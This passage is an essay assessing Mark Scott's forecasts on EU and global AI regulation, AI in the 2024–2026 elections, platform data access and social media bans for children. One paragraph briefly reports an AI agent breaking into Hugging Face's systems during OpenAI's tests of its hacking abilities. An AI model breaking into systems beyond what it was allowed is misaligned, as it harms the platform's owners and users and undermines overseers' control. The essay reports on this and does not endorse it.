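The delay applies to the most expensive part of the law, which protects people who apply for jobs or loans. It does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to keep out of the law in 2023. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models for systemic risks, fine their developers and demand that they withdraw a model. "Competitiveness first" is therefore a fair summary of how the EU treated high-risk systems, but not of how it treated the most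 powerful models.

South Korea only partly fits the forecast. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 as planned, although the government delayed fines by at least a year.

In June 2026, Scott wrote that the EU had just rolled back its risk-based rules. The privacy changes took longer. Parliamentary committees were still working on the package that month, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update June 2026* (2026), and the Irish government inherited it in July, when it began its six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. Scores of European academics called on Ireland to step aside from digital negotiations. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in the country, and CEPA's *Ireland's Digital Tightrope* puts American investment there at €800 billion.

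Scott (2026), in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe’s Digital Agenda is Really Set*, disagreed with the academics. He compared the presidency to chairing a board meeting and argued that Ireland's published aims closely tracked the Commission's own. The *Policy Programme* (2026) of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU does list competitiveness first, ahead of values and security. This is consistent with Scott's reporting from Brussels in March, which traced the deregulatory mood to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and to the strength of centre-right parties in all the EU institutions, with American attacks as a secondary cause.

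Scott is persuasive about where the agenda came from. But the country that chairs the Council also drafts compromises that can matter a great deal. As chair in November 2023, Spain wrote the text that helped rescue the rules for general-purpose models. Ireland could have similar influence over the Omnibus without having chosen its direction.

### Scott's corrections and the Brussels effect

In June 2026, Scott listed among his mistakes a forecast he had made just after Trump's election victory in November 2024, that the new administration would treat China as harshly as Trump's first had. He had imagined a "digital Cold War" in which middle powers such as Brazil, South Korea and Britain would have to balance American hostility to China against their own need to deal with it.

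Trump turned out to be more transactional. After direct appeals from Nvidia, his administration let the company ship some of its advanced chips to China. American bureaucracy and Chinese reluctance to depend on US chips then stalled the trade. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments discussed working together on AI governance. Yet at the end of that month, a day after the US defence secretary had praised relations with China, the Commerce Department closed a possible loophole for chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Scott concluded that he had assumed US policy was more coordinated than it was.

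Scott may have overcorrected slightly. A September commentary that appears alongside Bruegel's *How can Europe address its pressing AI compute infrastructure shortfall?* (2026) argues that the United States is trying to force a split with China over AI and is putting its allies in a no-win position. Scott had originally predicted a similar dilemma for the middle powers.

The AI rules outside the West that Scott had overlooked take different forms. Japan combines public money for research with voluntary guidelines. Its regulators can request information and publicly shame companies that do not comply, but cannot fine them. Singapore, which approaches AI rules as a trading nation, has published a framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and is working on standards that would make different countries' rules compatible. Scott conceded that much of this was closer to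 voluntary guidance than to law.

These examples are weak support for the Brussels effect. Of the three countries he discussed, only Brazil had drafted something close to the AI Act, and it had not passed the bill. Japan and Singapore had seen the European model and chosen another. South Korea, which passed a comprehensive law, supports the theory better. But the EU's delay gives governments still drafting laws a reason to wait, and American tariff threats add a cost to copying EU rules that the bloc's large consumer market may not offset.

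The theory fits companies better. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused. The firms that signed would evidently rather accept European rules than leave the market, but their signing does not show that they changed their models for customers elsewhere.

Scott's last correction on AI policy concerned Britain. In a January 2025 newsletter, he urged the Labour government to make its digital rules a selling point by letting companies test new products under them, and to steer pension funds towards British technology firms. None of it happened, and in June 2026 he wrote that he had misjudged the political inertia. This is harsh on his earlier self, since he had ended the newsletter by saying he saw no government plan for any of it.

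### The return of safety in autumn 2026

Safety returned to the news a month after these corrections, in July, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then said that its own models had done it while the company was testing their hacking abilities. By September, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) was describing a frenzy of headlines about AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for slower development. On 23 September, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council. Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI, according to *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026).

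Scott wrote in February 2025 that competition was now the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide, though he said safety would continue to play a role. Within twenty months this no longer matched what leaders were talking about, but it remains a better description of the rules they are willing to make.

The White House is the clearest example. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These commitments go further than the AI Act on auditors, but they are voluntary.

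Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing where appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron, who had hosted the summit that Scott saw as the end of the safety agenda, was now sponsoring a safety declaration with the same weakness Scott had seen in the communiqué. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

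None of these initiatives gives a regulator power over a company. The Commission's powers over companies that provide general-purpose models come from a law that negotiators agreed on in 2023, before the turn to competitiveness.

Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks among its aims. The plan is more ambitious than what Scott saw in London in June, but it has not yet produced a law. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in September that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and its copyright law made training such models illegal. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*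 (Breese, 2026) quotes him as unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first.

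## AI in elections and the shortage of evidence

As governments lost interest in regulating AI, Scott grew more worried about what it could do to elections. He urged calm in 2024, but in January 2026 he told readers it was "time to freak out". He did not expect AI to decide the results in either year. By 2026 he feared that large numbers of cheap fakes would destroy voters' trust, a harm that is hard to measure with the data platforms release.

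### The 2024 election series

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, just as tools for faking voices and pictures became easy to use. In January 2024, a robocall in New Hampshire used an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice to discourage his supporters from voting. That year, POLITICO's series Bots and Ballots covered how election officials and fact-checkers were coping. The series also examined how technology companies used marketing and lobbying to look responsible, according to Duque (2025), in *Politico examines AI's democratic impact through Bots and Ballots*.

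Scott reported on Moldova's efforts against Russian disinformation made with AI, and wrote more general articles on deepfakes and the "AI election". In May 2024 he discussed the coming European Parliament election on the POLITICO podcast *How Russian disinformation could skew EU election*, which covered cloned voices and fake videos of politicians, but also Europe's "modest successes" against Russian campaigns. He had hoped to compare digital tactics in countries from Pakistan and Portugal to Britain and the United States, but admitted in *The Fake News Factory*, a July 2025 newsletter, that he got no further than the AI articles.

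He later described the series as asking everyone to calm down, but its headlines were less reassuring. One was "Deepfakes, distrust and disinformation: Welcome to the AI election", and Aspen Digital summarised that article as covering experts' growing concern over how easily people could fake images of candidates. Reporting the experts' concern did not mean endorsing it, but some readers in 2024 may have missed the call for calm.

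Scott was calm because he thought people's votes depend on much more than what they see online. He told the Atlantic Council that platforms such as TikTok are one part of a media diet that also includes traditional news and conversations with friends and family. Good research supports this view. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on generative AI and elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted for 2024 did not happen. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

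These experiments tested ordinary campaigning, so they don't rule out a larger effect from a convincing fake released just before a vote. But anyone who claimed in 2024 that deepfakes would swing elections needed to explain why deepfakes would work when billions of dollars of advertising mostly had not.

### The January 2026 forecast

When Scott changed his advice, he still argued that expecting AI to skew a result did not give voters enough credit. He worried instead about the volume of convincing fakes, which now cost almost nothing to make. Fact-checkers can debunk one false video, but voters who see hundreds may start to doubt everything, including genuine footage. Campaigns add to the confusion by using AI for legitimate material. He predicted that the US midterms would be the "AI slop" election, mainly because American law did little to stop such material from spreading.

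His main example came from Reset Tech, an advocacy group and one of the Atlantic Council's smaller donors. In 2025, more than 150 YouTube channels with 5.3 million followers published about 56,000 videos attacking the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, with AI-generated fakery. The videos had almost 1.2 billion views in total.

That is about 21,000 views per video, or 17 per person in Britain if all the views came from there. However, a view only shows that a video played. One person can generate hundreds of views, and some viewers may live in other countries or have already disliked Starmer. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to compare the opinions of people who saw the videos with those of similar people who did not. The figures are good evidence that somebody was producing fakes on a large scale, which was part of Scott's point, but they do not show that viewers trusted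 politics less afterwards.

Other research gives some support to his fear about trust. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. That makes excessive doubt a more plausible danger than gullibility, though it does not show that AI causes the doubt. In a separate experiment, participants who learned that they had watched a deepfake lost some confidence in themselves. Each had seen one short clip, and the researchers did not check whether the effect lasted.

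By May 2026 Scott's main concern had changed, and he told paying subscribers that the greatest challenge to the midterms was the use of AI to profile voters rather than to create deepfakes. Campaigns can use personal data to guess what will persuade each voter, then send each one a different message. Outsiders would struggle to notice this, and the messages may be entirely true. But Simon and Altay found that AI-driven targeting had limited effectiveness in campaigns, so the difficulty of detecting it is not enough evidence to rank it as the greatest challenge.

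### The 2026 US midterms

Much of the AI material in the midterms came openly from campaigns. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading his own old tweets (Southern Maryland Chronicle, *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI*, 2026). The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman in Georgia, went further with a video in which his Democratic opponent, Jon Ossoff, appears to say that he has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. A spokesperson told The Express Tribune (2026) that the campaign would be "at the forefront" of new tactics.

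American law did little to restrain such videos. More than two dozen states have laws on political deepfakes, but most require only disclosure, as The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in April. Federal rules were unlikely because the Trump administration opposed any AI regulation.

Covert deception was a separate problem. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia and probably generated by AI falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Scott's January forecast had focused on social media. A chatbot may be more persuasive than a stranger's post because people ask it questions to get answers they can rely on.

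Scott was right that the legal limits were weak. By September, Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) described a flood of AI-generated campaign ads on the airwaves and social media. The campaigns' use of AI also fits Scott's argument in *The Fake News Factory* that domestic politicians, influencers and scammers do more damage online than foreign governments, which rarely know a community well enough to pass as members. His central claim, about trust, remains untested. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that AI was worsening an existing loss of faith in institutions, but he gave that expert judgement before the vote.

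An earlier case in Ireland supports Scott's doubt that one fake can decide a race. During the country's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and urged her supporters not to vote, but she won. Ball (2026) reported in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the head of Britain's Electoral Commission nevertheless thinks a similar video would move many votes in a British election.

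### Romania's annulled election

In Romania, a court acted on claims of online manipulation. Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian candidate who had been polling at about 5 percent, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. Two days before the runoff in December, the Constitutional Court annulled the result. It cited non-transparent use of digital technology and AI in the campaign and violations attributed to "state actors", according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*.

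The president had declassified five intelligence files. According to one, 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu became highly active two weeks before the vote. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* explains that nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had been mostly dormant, and that a channel on the messaging app Telegram apparently coordinated what they posted. People can run fake accounts and buy comments like this without generative AI.

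Scott was sceptical from the start, telling the Atlantic Council that there was clear evidence of clandestine promotion, but that most of it seemed legal and its effect on voters was unclear. In May 2025, in *Can we fix the digital transatlantic relationship?*, he wrote that a democratic country had annulled an election on "unsubstantiated claims". He conceded that the speed of events might have left judges no choice, but feared that they had handed ultranationalists an easy victory. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, had just won the first round of the rerun with 41 percent of the vote, but he lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest.

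He also criticised the European Commission for opening an investigation into TikTok under the DSA in December 2024, which he thought made it easier to accuse Brussels of using the law to change election results it disliked. Others thought the authorities had done too little. According to the DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (2024), 21 Romanian civil society groups complained two days after the first round that the Commission and the national regulator had failed to engage proactively with platforms. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) blamed TikTok for not labelling campaign material or curbing coordinated disinformation.

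In June 2026, Scott partly changed his mind, accepting that the operation to promote Georgescu was larger and more sophisticated than he had thought and that ties to the Kremlin were likely. There was new evidence of its scale, because TikTok had disclosed in 2025 that a network of 27,200 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, had mass-posted comments promoting Georgescu and a far-right party. But for the Russian link, Scott relied on the declassified files, which were already public when he called the claims unsubstantiated, and he acknowledged that they did not name Russia. Šlerka (2025), in *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, noted that nobody had yet proved Russian influence.

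Scott still considers it unproven that TikTok affected the result. About 18 months after the vote, the Commission had not published an assessment. Even an exact count of fake accounts would not measure how many real people saw the comments or voted differently because of them.

### Access to platform data

Scott thinks this lack of evidence affects most digital policy. In *Looking beyond the AI hype* (October 2025), he argued that governments make rules for platforms without measuring what the platforms do. Researchers lack reliable figures on how many people see and react to posts, and details of how recommendation systems choose what to show. Meta had offered some of this data through CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts, but closed it in 2024. He also called the fixation on AI a mistake because it drew money and attention away from social media. His alarm about AI fakes three months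 later is compatible with that view, since the fakes spread mainly on the platforms he wants to study.

Scott used the newsletter to introduce a report he wrote with colleagues at Columbia University and the Hertie School after a year of workshops with more than 120 experts. They propose a shared system for collecting and analysing platform data, which would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Cheaper measures include training researchers to keep personal data secure, helping new groups apply for access, and making different countries' rules compatible.

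The authors want governments and private donors to share the cost. Scott admitted that they would be hard to persuade. The US government had cut its funding for the field, and many charities were moving their money to AI. Scott has a professional interest in the proposal because his work includes data access.

The DSA gives researchers two ways to get data from the largest platforms. They can ask the platforms for data that is already public, or apply through a national regulator for internal data needed to study risks to society. The second route opened in October 2025. Applicants must meet conditions on independence and data security. Britain passed a law in 2025 that lets the government create a similar system, and Scott joined a taskforce on how to implement it. In the United States, researchers depend largely on data that companies volunteer.

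Researchers' legal rights to data have not guaranteed them access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made public data too hard to obtain. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) uses the Romanian election to compare the data that researchers need with what TikTok offers. Researchers have to specify the internal data they want without knowing what the company holds.

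Scott describes the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act as mostly transparency laws that hold companies to their own policies, and says they are not about foreign interference. That description is too narrow for the DSA, which explicitly requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. That requirement is a reason to give researchers the data, because a regulator cannot judge whether a platform has reduced a risk that nobody can measure.

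Better access to platform data would still not show how people voted. Researchers would have to combine that data with surveys or run experiments. In one such experiment, researchers removed political adverts from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election, and found no effect on turnout or on how legitimate people thought the election was. Outsiders cannot run a study like that without the company's cooperation.

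### Social media bans for children

Scott applies the same standard to bans on social media for children. Australia began keeping under-16s off most platforms in December 2025, and he expected other governments to study the results before copying it, but they did not wait. By June 2026 he was predicting that Britain and several EU countries would adopt or propose bans by the end of the year.

Besides the lack of evidence that bans work, he objects that they require age checks for everyone, which means collecting identity documents or face scans that can leak. He would rather make platforms safer for users of all ages.

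Supporters can reply that a child who is 13 now will be an adult before researchers finish a long-term study. The companies also control much of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof lets them benefit from withholding it. Scott accepts part of this argument. He blames platforms' refusal to allow independent scrutiny for leading governments to consider bans.

The reply is a good argument for acting early, but not for any particular measure. A ban can cut children off from friends and useful information, so its supporters need a reason to think it will do more good than safer design. Scott expected the new rules to provide evidence about which protections work. Governments could make that more likely by collecting data before a ban starts and setting a date to review it.
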